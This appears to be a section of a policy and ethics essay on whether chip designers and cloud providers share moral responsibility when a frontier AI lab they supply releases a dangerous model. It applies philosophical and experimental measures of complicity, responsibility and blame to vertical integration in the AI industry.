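A company can be an accomplice only if someone else does wrong, so the example has to be hypothetical. Suppose that Anthropic trains a model mostly on Google's TPUs, finds in testing that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and releases it anyway, and that thousands of people die as a result.

The wrong is extremely bad, but its badness is the same for everyone who contributed, including the power company, so we can't use it to compare Google with the other contributors.

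Google's contribution was voluntary because it chose to sign the contract, which runs to 2033. Google might say that it was already bound by the time of the disaster, but paying damages for breaking the contract would be far less serious than thousands of deaths.

Google also knew that it was contributing, since it must have expected Anthropic to use its TPUs for AI work. According to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, over 400,000 bought outright and over 600,000 rented through Google's cloud, and uses them mainly for training.

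Most of the verdict depends on whether Google knew that Anthropic was doing wrong, which is much less clear. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its operations, but it describes commercial insight into how the business runs and how much computing it needs. Neither would reveal an alarming test result that Anthropic had decided to ignore. Google could truthfully reply that nobody told it, but that reply is weaker if Google never asked. Its stake, worth about $147 billion at the IPO price, gave Anthropic a good reason to answer its questions, and its own frontier lab could have understood the answers.

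Google's help was important but not essential. Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software Anthropic built to choose between them. Anthropic could probably have trained this one model elsewhere, somewhat later, but it could not have replaced a million TPUs quickly. Google could have cut off the chips Anthropic rented, though not those it had bought. Cutting off chips would not have recalled a model that was already in use. Google had planned computing capacity with Anthropic but, as far as we have supposed, had no part in planning the model or its release.

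Google owned more than an eighth of Anthropic, so it wanted the company to bring in revenue, and releasing the model served that purpose. But Google did not want Anthropic to disregard the danger.

On these facts, Google would be a fairly minor accomplice if it knew nothing about the test results, and a serious one if it had learned of them and left the cluster running. If the model had been Gemini, Lepora and Goodin's factors would not apply to Google's decision, because Google would have done the wrong itself.

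Google could also argue that if it stopped backing a careful lab, careless ones would take the lead. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity can be the right choice on balance, as it may have been for aid workers whose departure would have left refugees to starve. Google might be right, but a backer makes a great deal of money if it believes this argument, so it ought to check rather than take the lab's word for it.

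### Can the lab refuse its backer?

A critic of these partnerships would say that they give a hyperscaler most of the benefits of owning the lab while still letting it claim to be only an intermediary. The financial part of this criticism is plainly right. By the time of Anthropic's IPO, Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in the company and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. They also rent it chips and take a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, which was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

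The reply is that the excuse is sound because the labs govern themselves. Amazon could not order Anthropic to release a model or hold one back. The best evidence that a lab can defy its backer is that OpenAI went to Amazon for chips and money over Microsoft's objections and came away with better terms from Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, and it has begun leasing data centres for which it will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. In October its commitments for computing and infrastructure totalled $542 billion to $567 billion, and no single cloud company's guaranteed minimum reached a quarter of that.

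This shows that each lab can do without any one of its backers, but not that it can do without all of them, and there are few others to turn to. Some of the alternatives also have ties to existing backers. Broadcom is Google's partner in supplying Anthropic with TPUs, and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of chip rent.

Backers can also influence a lab through funding terms, even when none of them can outvote it. Hart and Honoré made an exception to their rule about intervening choices for people who give others a reason to act, and some of the contracts come close to that exception. The Broadcom notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A lab that owes two suppliers more than $230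 billion, whether or not it uses what they supply, will find it expensive to delay a release for another three months of testing. If the lab releases too early, a backer that tied its funding to revenue will have helped give it a reason to do so.

It would be unfair to put much weight on this, though. Anthropic sought the capacity because it wanted to train larger models, and almost every investor wants revenue. Paying a lab to grow is still very different from paying it to skip a test. How different depends partly on how demanding the targets are, and Anthropic redacted the targets in the contracts it filed.

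A backer with no vote can still put pressure on a lab it sees doing something reckless. It can suspend the lab's rented chips, withhold further money or stop selling its models. Sales through the three big clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. A company with that sort of leverage can't claim to have been a bystander. A company about to invest billions is also well placed to ask for the right to see test results that reveal dangers. If it asked and was refused, it has a better excuse than if it preferred not to know.

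So the critic is right about the profits and mostly wrong about control. A hyperscaler that partners with a lab has bargaining power, a partial view of the lab's work and a reason to want it to sell more, but it can't give the lab orders, see everything or replace the people in charge, as an owner could. Its excuse is therefore weaker than an ordinary supplier's, but still real.

The excuse also covers only what the hyperscaler did before the lab made its choice, and hyperscalers act afterwards too. Cen and colleagues point out that when relationships between organisations form a loop, neither party is clearly upstream of the other. Amazon supplies the chips on which OpenAI will train and run models, and then sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. In October Amazon (2026) announced that it had added several models to Bedrock, its service for running them, including two that OpenAI built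 for cybersecurity. If someone used one of these to attack a hospital through Bedrock, Amazon could not say that OpenAI alone had decided to make it available. Microsoft is in the same position because it builds its own products on OpenAI's models. In both cases the hyperscaler decides after the lab does, and only the customer or user makes a choice after that.

### Selling chips for a rival's own data centre

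Google and Amazon used to keep their custom chips in their own data centres and rent them out. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Google did not name the buyers, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in April that it would consider selling to AI labs. *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to ship Trainium systems to customers' sites from late 2027.

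A company that rents out a chip knows roughly how heavily its customer is using it and can switch it off, but loses both abilities once it has sold and delivered the chip. If Google sells TPUs to a rival, its position in this respect is much closer to Nvidia's. The sale would lead to harm only through the rival's decision to train a model, as would a sale by Nvidia.

Google trains frontier models itself, so it can't honestly claim, as an ordinary component maker fairly could, that it is unable to judge what its customers build. It has a good idea of what a given number of TPUs can produce in a few months, and it knows from its own safety tests what dangerous skills models of that size are likely to have. American courts have taken a similar line with manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of experts in their field, and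 Google is an expert in its own field.

That knowledge covers what anyone could do with such chips. It is harder for Google to know what this particular buyer is doing with them. Google can't tell from its own tests whether a rival has skipped safety tests or left its model's weights poorly guarded. A buyer's published safety policy will help a little. Otherwise Google may be nearly as ignorant as Nvidia, though with a better excuse, since rivals try hard to keep their plans from each other.

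Suppliers learn something about their customers' models by providing technical support. These chips are difficult to use well, so suppliers send engineers to help. A few Amazon employees helped the start-up Reactor get its model running on Trainium. Google has tuned its TPU software for Qwen3.5, an outside developer's open-weight model, and plans to do the same for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. An engineer who makes a model run faster learns a good deal about how it is built. She need not learn whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen, and usually has no reason to find out. But the work makes it harder for the supplier to claim that the chip was a general-purpose product whose uses did not concern it. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic's use of TPUs to overtake Google DeepMind's by 2029, which would make a rival the largest user of Google's chips.

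A company might try to separate its chip sales team from its model developers so that it could again plead ignorance of the risks. Amazon would struggle to do so, because the same executive, Peter DeSantis, oversees both. At Google, too, the separation would protect a rival's secrets but give the company little excuse, because the board would still know that one division was selling machines whose dangers another division had measured.

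Closer scrutiny of customers by integrated firms can raise competition concerns. If Google asked a rival lab for its test results before selling it TPUs, it would be collecting the kind of sensitive technical information that worried the FTC's staff. If Google then refused to sell, the rival would say that safety was a pretext for keeping a competitor short of chips, and it might be right. Nvidia would arouse less suspicion by asking for the same results, because it has no comparable frontier model to protect.

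An outside auditor could avoid part of the problem. It would examine the buyer's tests and security and tell Google only whether they met a standard that was published in advance and applied to every buyer, including Gemini's developers. Google would then learn enough to decide whether to sell, but very little that would help it compete. This would require an auditor that both sides trust and a standard strict enough to be meaningful.

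Google already limits sales for commercial reasons. Pichai told investors in July that the company's first priority was to allocate what it needed "to compete at the frontier". If Google will hold back chips to keep its own model competitive, it could also hold them back from a buyer that refuses to test its models for pathogen risks.

A supplier that refuses to sell to a reckless lab can still hinder it, even if the lab can go to Nvidia. Lepora and Goodin's third factor gives a replaceable helper less blame than an essential one, but replacing Amazon or Google would cost the lab more. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon's Trainium3 chip will sell for $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip. It also found that Google's Ironwood TPU gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than two Nvidia chips at running a model. Without Amazon or Google, the lab would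 get less computing for its money or get it later, and in a shortage it might get none. The supplier could prevent the harm the lab would have done during that delay, and its best chance to do so is before the chips leave the warehouse.

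## Whether integration concentrates responsibility

If one firm designs the chips, runs the cloud and trains a model that causes a disaster, it would carry all the blame that three separate companies would have divided, provided that responsibility is a share of a fixed total. A larger share for one company would then mean a smaller one for the others. But responsibility may instead be a degree, a score for one company's part in the outcome. Several companies could then each have the full score, so the single firm would not necessarily be more responsible than each of the three. People seem comfortable with both ideas, since participants in the oil-spill experiment could assign blame either way.

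### When the harm depended on every company

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain degrees of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If he wins 11–0, no single supporter could have, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other changes needed to make the result depend on a particular vote. If that number is k, the vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Anything that did not help to cause the outcome scores 0. In the close election, k is 0, so each winning vote scores 1. In the landslide, five other supporters would have had to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each vote scores 1/6.

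Now suppose that a lab could not have trained a dangerous model without one company's chips and another company's data centres, and that nobody else would have trained it. The resulting harm depended on each of the three companies, so each scores 1, which means full responsibility on this measure. The scores can add up to 3 because they are not shares of a total. If the three had been one firm, the harm would have depended on that firm's decision to go ahead, so the firm would also score 1. A merger therefore reduces the number of responsible parties from three to one without raising anyone's score.

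Merging with the lab does not raise a replaceable supplier's score for supplying chips, even though the merged firm scores higher than the supplier did. Suppose the lab bought chips from two designers and could have managed with either designer's chips alone. Each designer then scores 1/2. If one of them merges with the lab, supplying its chips still scores 1/2. The merged firm scores 1 only because it now includes the lab, whose decision to train already scored 1.

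This measure shows only whether the harm depended on a particular act and, if not, how close it came to doing so, which makes it a poor guide to guilt. If the data centre had only one source of electricity, the power station also scores 1, and so does ASML if nobody else could have made the machines that printed the chips. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which they consider necessary for a moral verdict. They also point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election score 1, although one voter among a hundred might feel less responsible. For some cases they propose giving bigger contributions more weight, but even under that formula anything on which the harm depended outright scores 1, however small its contribution.

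Some philosophers would score these cases almost the other way round. They think a gunman whose bullet was enough to kill is fully responsible for the death, even if someone else's bullet would have killed the victim too. If it took both bullets, they think each gunman is less than fully responsible, because each supplied only part of what killed the victim. By this reasoning, a chip designer in a fragmented chain is partly responsible for the harm and an integrated firm is fully responsible, so integration does raise the score. But the firm scores higher only because it performed three acts instead of one, not because integration made any of them worse.

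Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, to account for what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

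A merger can substantially change blame in this sense. Suppose an independent chip designer has seen no test results and thinks there is a 2% chance that a lab's model will cause a catastrophe. An integrated firm has read the results for a similar model of its own and puts the chance at 40%. If, in both cases, any catastrophe would depend on the chips, the designer's degree of blame is 0.02 and the firm's is 0.4. If a catastrophe does happen, the company that designed the chips has a degree of responsibility of 1 in either case.

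The designer may deserve a higher score than this. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. A lawyer could argue that the court should judge the doctor by what he would have believed if he had read the literature and checked the patient. Similarly, a designer that could have had the lab's test results by asking might deserve a score of 0.4. Ownership matters here because of the knowledge it brings, as in the case of the chip division that Google spins off overnight.

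### Shares of a rise in risk

Bartling and Fischbacher devised a measure of shares to explain whom people punished in their delegation games. An observer starts with expectations about how people in each position usually behave, and these expectations imply some probability of harm. Each act then raises or lowers that probability. To find one party's share, the observer adds up the changes that its own acts made, counts the result as zero if it is negative, and divides it by the total for all the parties:

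share = one party's rise ÷ the sum of every party's rise

If the harm never happens, everyone's share is zero.

Suppose observers initially put the chance of some terrible harm at 0.1. A chip designer agrees to supply a lab, which raises the chance to 0.3, and a cloud company agrees to host the lab's work, which raises it to 0.5. The lab then trains its model so recklessly that the harm follows, bringing the chance to 1, for a total rise of 0.9.

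| Step | Probability before | Probability after | Rise | Share if the companies are separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the chips | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 22% |
| Host the work | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22% |
| Train recklessly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 56% |

An integrated firm that took all three steps would be responsible for the whole rise of 0.9, a share of 100%. That is nearly twice the lab's share and four and a half times the chip designer's, so integration concentrates responsibility on this measure.

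But the firm has 100% of the responsibility only because the shares must add up to 100% and there is nobody else to take one. Its share falls if somebody else contributes to the risk. Suppose that reckless training raises the probability only to 0.6 and an attacker who misuses the model causes the rest of the increase. The attacker then has 44% and the integrated firm 56%, the same share the lab had in the first example, even though the firm also supplied the chips and the data centre.

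No share of responsibility is assigned to luck, because Bartling and Fischbacher hold that only people can be responsible. If a very careful integrated firm raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, and the disaster then happens through a freak accident, the firm's share is 100%, the same as if it had been reckless. If no disaster happens, even a reckless firm's share is zero. A share of 100% therefore means only that nobody else made the harm more likely, and doesn't measure how badly the firm behaved.

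The shares also depend on what observers expected. Suppose a lab is notorious for ignoring its own tests, and observers start at 0.1 only because they doubt anyone will sell it chips. When a designer sells it some, the probability rises to 0.9. Hosting raises it to 0.95 and training to 1. The designer's share is now 89%, and the lab's is only 6%. The lab shouldn't become less responsible for its recklessness just because observers expected it, even though selling chips to such a lab does seem very serious.

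Bartling and Fischbacher intended their measure as a simple description of how people assign responsibility, and it does that fairly well, accounting for 42% of the variation in punishment in their experiments, compared with 29% for a measure of unkind intentions and 21% for one based only on the outcome. For moral purposes, shares are most useful when there is a fixed total to divide, such as a bill. If the harm in the first example cost $9 billion, the three companies might pay $2 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion, while an integrated firm would have to pay it all.

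The law does not always divide responsibility among the people who caused a harm. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Their measure gives each child a responsibility of 1/2, but American courts commonly hold that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because there was another. If Billy has no money, a rule called joint and several liability lets the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy.

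### When a rival would have done the same

An integrated firm that trains its own model can't blame an intermediary, but it can still say that a rival would have caused the same harm anyway.

Suppose two integrated firms each release a model with complete instructions for the same pathogen, and attackers consult both, though either would have been enough. The harm would have depended on one firm only if the other had held back, so k is 1 and each firm scores 1/2. With three such firms, each would score 1/3. Integration neither creates nor removes the excuse that another model would have been enough. If each model had come from a separate chip designer, cloud company and lab, all six companies would have scored 1/2. Merging each group of three into one integrated firm leaves two scores of 1/2. The excuse would disappear only if one integrated firm bought the other, because the combined firm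 could then have stopped both releases with a single decision.

More often, one firm goes ahead with a release while a rival stands ready to do the same. The firm's score then depends on which imaginary situations we allow. If we imagine that the firm released nothing and everything else stayed the same, including the rival's inaction, there is no harm and the firm scores 1. If we reject that situation as unrealistic because the rival would have stepped in, we must also imagine the rival dropping its plan to do so, and the firm scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two scores when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's. Anyone using the measure therefore has to decide whether "the rival would have done it anyway" is a good excuse before calculating the score.

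Anselm and colleagues describe a measure by Engl that at least allows for uncertainty about what a rival would have done. It is roughly the probability that the harm would not have happened if the firm had acted differently. If there was a 70% chance that a rival would have caused the same harm, the firm scores 0.3.

Bartling and Fischbacher's measure gives stranger results. If the first firm's release makes the harm certain, that firm bears all the responsibility, and a rival that releases an equally dangerous model the next day bears none. If observers were sure from the start that one firm or another would cause the harm, as they might be in a reckless race between labs, no release raises the probability and every firm's share of responsibility is zero. Bartling and Fischbacher average over observers with different expectations, which makes such results less extreme unless all the observers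 are sure of the harm.

Ordinary people give some weight to whether someone was replaceable. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, told participants about a village where every ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. A ship was always built, and participants rated how responsible each of its three builders was. The more spare carpenters the village had, the less responsible they rated the carpenter who worked on the ship. The first spare made the biggest difference. Wu and Gerstenberg explain the ratings by the chance that at least one replacement would have stepped in. If two rivals would each do the same thing with a probability of 50%, that chance is 75%. Of the 50 people who judged the villagers, 32 gave ratings that fitted this explanation better than the assumption that equal contributors get equal credit, though the differences in their ratings were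 small.

These experiments provide little support for a firm that wants to escape blame. They tested only good outcomes, and Wu and Gerstenberg only predict that blame follows the same pattern. Participants who judged gears in a machine instead of villagers also gave lower ratings to gears with more spares. Gears can't deserve praise or blame, so the ratings may reflect how important a part was. Wu and Gerstenberg also cite an experiment in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. Traders can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't, which may explain their choice but doesn't justify it.

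There are strong reasons not to reduce a firm's blame because a rival would have caused the harm anyway. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) holds that people are responsible for an outcome if they chose freely, their conduct was one of its causes and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome, which lawyers call the NESS test. In one of the paper's examples, two snipers shoot the same victim, and one of them was certain to shoot whatever the other did. The other sniper couldn't have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being one of the killers, so he is responsible for the death. A firm that releases a dangerous model alongside a rival is in the same position.

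The condition about reasonable alternatives excuses some people. In another of their examples, a carjacker threatens to kill a driver, who gives up the car, and the carjacker then uses it in a bank robbery that injures people. It would be unreasonable to expect the driver to refuse. A firm that would lose revenue or fall behind its rivals by waiting has a much weaker excuse.

The excuse that another firm would have done it anyway also gets stronger as more firms do wrong. If ten firms release equally dangerous models, each scores 1/10, and an eleventh would reduce the blame of the first ten, although the victims would have just as much to complain about. The excuse is also partly self-fulfilling, since each firm may be going ahead only because it expects the others to. If it were a complete excuse, two firms that could each truthfully offer it would both escape blame for a disaster they both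 chose to risk.

A careful firm can still argue, as the backer of a careful lab can, that pulling out would leave the field to reckless rivals. But this argument holds only if the firm is more careful than those rivals, so a firm that releases a model as dangerous as theirs can't use it.

### Harms for which nobody is responsible

Sometimes several parties together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of two equally likely places. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other place.

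Something similar could happen in an AI supply chain. Suppose the cloud company and the lab can each run a safety filter, but the two filters interfere with each other, so exactly one should be on. Each company has to guess what the other will do, and both guess wrong, so both filters stay off and a user gets dangerous help. If neither company could have improved its chances by choosing differently, neither is responsible for the filters being off. (Real companies could talk to each other, and failing to do so would usually be a fault.) An integrated firm can decide which filter to run, so it is responsible if neither is on. Integration can therefore create new responsibility, which is different from concentrating responsibility that already existed.

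Braham and van Hees also define fragmented responsibility, in which different parties are responsible for different features of an outcome. They imagine a committee that hires Ben, a theorist, after the chair breaks a three-way tie. A member who voted for Alice, another theorist, is responsible for the fact that the committee hired a theorist but not for the fact that it hired a man. A similar division is natural in an AI supply chain. The chip designer may be responsible for the fact that a dangerous model arrived two years early, and the lab for the fact that the model will explain how to make a pathogen.

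The paper's main theorem is that any way of making decisions that never produces a void and never fragments responsibility must give one party, called a dictator, the power to force any outcome, whatever the others do. An integrated firm is the nearest thing to a dictator in the making of a model. It decides whether the model exists, what the model can do and when it goes on sale, so after a disaster the firm can't easily claim to be responsible only for the timing of the release.

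Braham and van Hees don't recommend dictators, so their argument doesn't necessarily favor integration. They think concentrated power is bad in itself and loses the benefit of what other people know. They don't want to accept voids either, and mention the Bhopal gas leak and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as cases where a void would let guilty managers escape responsibility. They prefer to accept some fragmentation, which is often harmless because it reflects the different parts people played.

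Braham and van Hees's theorem is about individual people, and no one person at Google decides everything about Gemini. Voids and fragmentation can therefore reappear among an integrated firm's employees even if there are none between companies. The theorem also shows only that some combination of choices will lead to a void or to fragmentation. That combination may never occur in practice, so the theorem gives no reason to think that most disasters in fragmented chains would be nobody's fault.

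### Duties and the ability to prevent harm

Forward-looking responsibility (called "prospective" in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins 2018) can fall on whoever is able to prevent a harm. For example, a strong swimmer ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond even if she had nothing to do with his falling in.

If three strong swimmers see a child drowning in a pond, each has the full duty to rescue the child if the others don't, because wading a third of the way in would not save anyone. They can divide the cost of their ruined clothes afterwards. In the same way, if a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab can each stop a dangerous training run, each has a full duty to stop it. If they merge, the combined firm has that duty, but it is no greater than the one the lab already had.

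But integration can also add to the total of what companies ought to do, because it can give a firm abilities that none of the separate companies had. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in the lab's tests but sometimes complies when a particular chip rounds its numbers more coarsely. The lab may not have that chip, and the chip designer may not have the model. An integrated firm has both, so it can find the fault and ought to look for it. Separate companies might have a duty to arrange a joint test, but each would need the other's agreement.

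Integration may also make a duty harder to ignore. Psychologists have found that people feel less responsible for helping in an emergency when more bystanders are present. Similarly, if three companies could each stop a training run, each may wait for the others to act, whereas the board of an integrated firm has no other company to wait for.

One objection to basing duties on ability is that it is unfair to capable companies. If a careless start-up's model escapes and only Google can shut it down, because the start-up rents Google's computers, Google has to fix a problem it didn't cause. Google does have that duty, but the start-up is still at fault for the escape, and Google can charge it for the work.

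A more practical worry is that companies could escape duties by choosing not to have the ability to carry them out. A supplier might refuse to look at a lab's test results, or sign a contract that gives it no right to suspend the lab's account. To prevent this, when assigning duties we have to count the abilities a company could easily have acquired as well as those it has. Otherwise an integrated firm could shed its duties by splitting itself up.

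Chockler and Halpern suggest also using their measure to check how well a system copes with failures. If the system's success depends on a single component, that component scores 1, and designers should add a backup. When the outcome is a disaster, a score of 1 is desirable, because a harm that depends on each of three companies won't happen if any one of them refuses to go ahead. If the three merge, only one firm is left that could refuse. It is unclear how often separate suppliers would refuse, but an integrated firm should at least assume that nobody else will stop it if it makes a mistake.

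## Divided work and missing outside checks inside one company

When one company designs the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model, only people inside it can refuse to go ahead with a dangerous project. Critics of integration doubt that they will. They think a merger hides who is responsible without fixing anything, because the same people still divide the same work, but outsiders see less of it and no other company can object.

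### Many hands under one roof

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the many-hands problem in a 1980 article about how many officials contribute to a government's policy. He preferred to judge responsibility person by person, asking whether someone's act or omission had made a difference and whether she had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming everyone involved, which treats the official who pushed the policy through like the one who argued against it.

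Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The software had errors, the machine lacked the hardware safety locks of earlier models, and its operators had got used to cryptic error messages. The same company made both the machine and its software, but that didn't prevent the accidents or make it easy to say who was at fault.

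Something similar could happen with a frontier model. Suppose the data team leaves some virology papers in the training data, expecting the safety team to train the model not to discuss them. The safety team does so, but tests only short conversations. A product team later allows much longer ones, in which the model refuses less reliably. It assumes the security team's filter will catch anything serious, but that filter was also built for short conversations. Each team had a plausible reason for what it did. Even if the company is an agent that can deserve blame, nobody in it may have thought that stopping the release was their job.

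### "Not my role"

Programmers have long divided large systems into modules that other people can use without understanding how they work inside. Widder and Nafus argue that this habit also shapes how engineers think about responsibility. The AI practitioners they interviewed readily agreed that their systems could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

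Several people blamed the way their employer had divided the work. One said nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI, and he had no time set aside for it. At another company, a researcher who talked to customers thought he might have something to add to the ethics assessments, but engineers usually filled them in, and he said it "was not my role". A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, because it let him ignore some of the social questions.

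Even the paperwork was divided among different people. One team had a contractor write the document describing its model's limits. An engineer filling in a privacy questionnaire couldn't say how securely his team stored its data because the IT department was responsible for that.

This may not fully carry over to the divisions of one large firm, because Widder and Nafus were mainly interested in people who work outside the biggest integrated companies and whose work passes through other firms before anyone uses it. They drew participants from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and found some through existing contacts, so the sample isn't representative.

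The excuses about roles and time should still apply in a company that designs the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model, because they depend on how an employer organises its staff, and a firm with more layers has more teams to pass a question to. The excuses about unknown customers should be harder to make there. One interviewee expected to lose track of what his clients were doing once there were 10,000 of them, but a TPU engineer has one enormous customer inside her own company and knows roughly what it is training.

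Engineers sometimes resist quietly. A client asked one interviewee's team for a system to track garment workers, and she watched videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. This probably wouldn't work for a company's most important product, because managers would notice the delay and give the job to someone else.

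### What a common board can do

A defender of integration can reply that a common board can assign the duty. It can name one executive, let her see every team's test results, and forbid any frontier training run to continue without her approval. Separate companies could arrange this only by contract, and each would have to share secrets with the others. Widder and Nafus's most modest proposal, in which each team documents only its part of a system, also depends on a manager with authority across teams to decide who documents what. When the teams belong to separate companies, no manager has that authority over all of them.

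If the board doesn't assign the duty to check how the teams' work fits together, that is the board's own failure, and it is fairly easy to identify. In the virology example, the teams' ignorance of each other's assumptions may partly excuse them, but the board could have given someone that duty.

So the many-hands problem does not mean that integration must hide responsibility. But a board that can assign a duty may fail to do so, or may assign it badly. The executive in charge of safety might report to the one in charge of the launch date, and will also depend on what other people choose to tell her. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but had no chance to contribute to it, although people in his position may be the first to know that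 something is wrong.

A simple way to check whether a firm has really assigned the duty is to ask the heads of its chip, cloud and model divisions, separately, who could stop the current training run today and what evidence would make that person do it. If they name three different people, the firm hasn't assigned the duty to anyone.

### The hospital with the faulty transcripts

People outside the firm have a different problem, which is getting it to stop or repair a harm. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital uses an electronic records system, a model that turns doctors' speech into text, and a model that reads the records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the speech model overall but makes it worse at recognizing certain medical terms spoken in certain accents. Mistakes get into the records, the sepsis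 model misses high-risk patients, and it isn't obvious to anyone why.

They then ask what could happen next if one firm owned the records system and both models, and if separate companies did:

| Response | One integrated firm | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | The hospital can't easily drop one feature, and leaving the firm altogether is expensive | The hospital can replace the sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same transcripts |
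| Correct the fault | The firm can test everything together, but in its own time | Difficult if the companies don't know about each other or won't cooperate |
| Compensate the victims | A court could establish liability, but the hospital would struggle to get information | Refunds are easier to get, but it may be impossible to prove who was liable |
| Prevent a repeat | The firm can act alone | The companies have to agree |

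Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues conclude that an integrated firm leaves outsiders with little power and fewer ways to get redress. The firm has little reason to admit fault and can blame the hospital for setting the product up badly. But their comparison is more mixed than their conclusion, because the integrated firm is also better placed to find the fault and prevent a repeat, and a victim may have a better chance of proving liability against it.

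In a third version, one company owns all the models, but a separate company runs the records system. The records company can see both how the models change and what happens in the hospitals, so it may notice a problem early and press for a repair, a check that is lost under full integration.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues base all of this on analysis. They did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork, and did not count how often real hospitals got redress from either kind of supplier. They also set aside threats to public safety to concentrate on everyday harms. With catastrophic risks, where prevention matters most, the integrated firm has the advantage if it chooses to use it. Their point about information is the part of the argument that applies best to these risks. When one firm owns every component, outsiders learn about a fault only if the firm discloses it, voluntarily or because the law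 requires it, or if the resulting harm reveals it.

### How often would somebody refuse?

Dividing the work among separate companies also gives more of them a chance to refuse a dangerous project. Suppose the project needs a lab, a chip designer and a cloud company, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one integrated firm does all three jobs and also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the project is stopped is only 10%.

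This advantage mostly disappears if the lab can choose between suppliers. With two chip designers and two cloud companies, suppliers block the lab only if both chip designers or both cloud companies refuse, and the probability is 0.01 for each pair. The project then goes ahead with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, so refusals stop it about 12% of the time.

A lack of information has the same effect as competition. Suppose there is only one chip designer and one cloud company, but neither has seen the lab's test results, so each has only a 0.01 probability of refusing. The result is again about 12%.

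The comparison changes when rivals are racing. If either of two integrated firms could carry out the project, it is stopped only if both refuse, which has a 1% chance of happening. If two rival labs have their own data centres but need the same chip designer, the designer can stop both by refusing, so the project fails about 11% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that refusals stop the project |
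|---|---|
| One integrated firm | 10% |
| One lab, one chip designer, one cloud company | 27% |
| One lab, two chip designers, two cloud companies | 12% |
| One lab, with one supplier of each kind that rarely refuses | 12% |
| Two rival integrated firms | 1% |
| Two rival labs that need the same chip designer | 11% |

An outside check therefore depends mostly on whether some supplier is hard to replace and knows enough to object. ASML is hard to replace and stays outside even the most integrated firm. But it sells its lithography machines long before anyone uses the resulting chips to train a particular model, so it can hardly object to that model.

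The numbers are invented, and assuming that the companies decide independently favors the fragmented chain, because companies that read the same news and want the same revenue will tend to refuse or agree together. If they always did, the fragmented chain would stop the project only 10% of the time, the same as the integrated firm. An integrated firm might also refuse more often than a lab would, because it knows more about how its chips and models work together. It would have to refuse 27% of the time to match three necessary companies, but only 12% of the time to match a chain with alternative suppliers. Suppliers that can't tell dangerous projects from harmless ones would also block 27% of the harmless ones.

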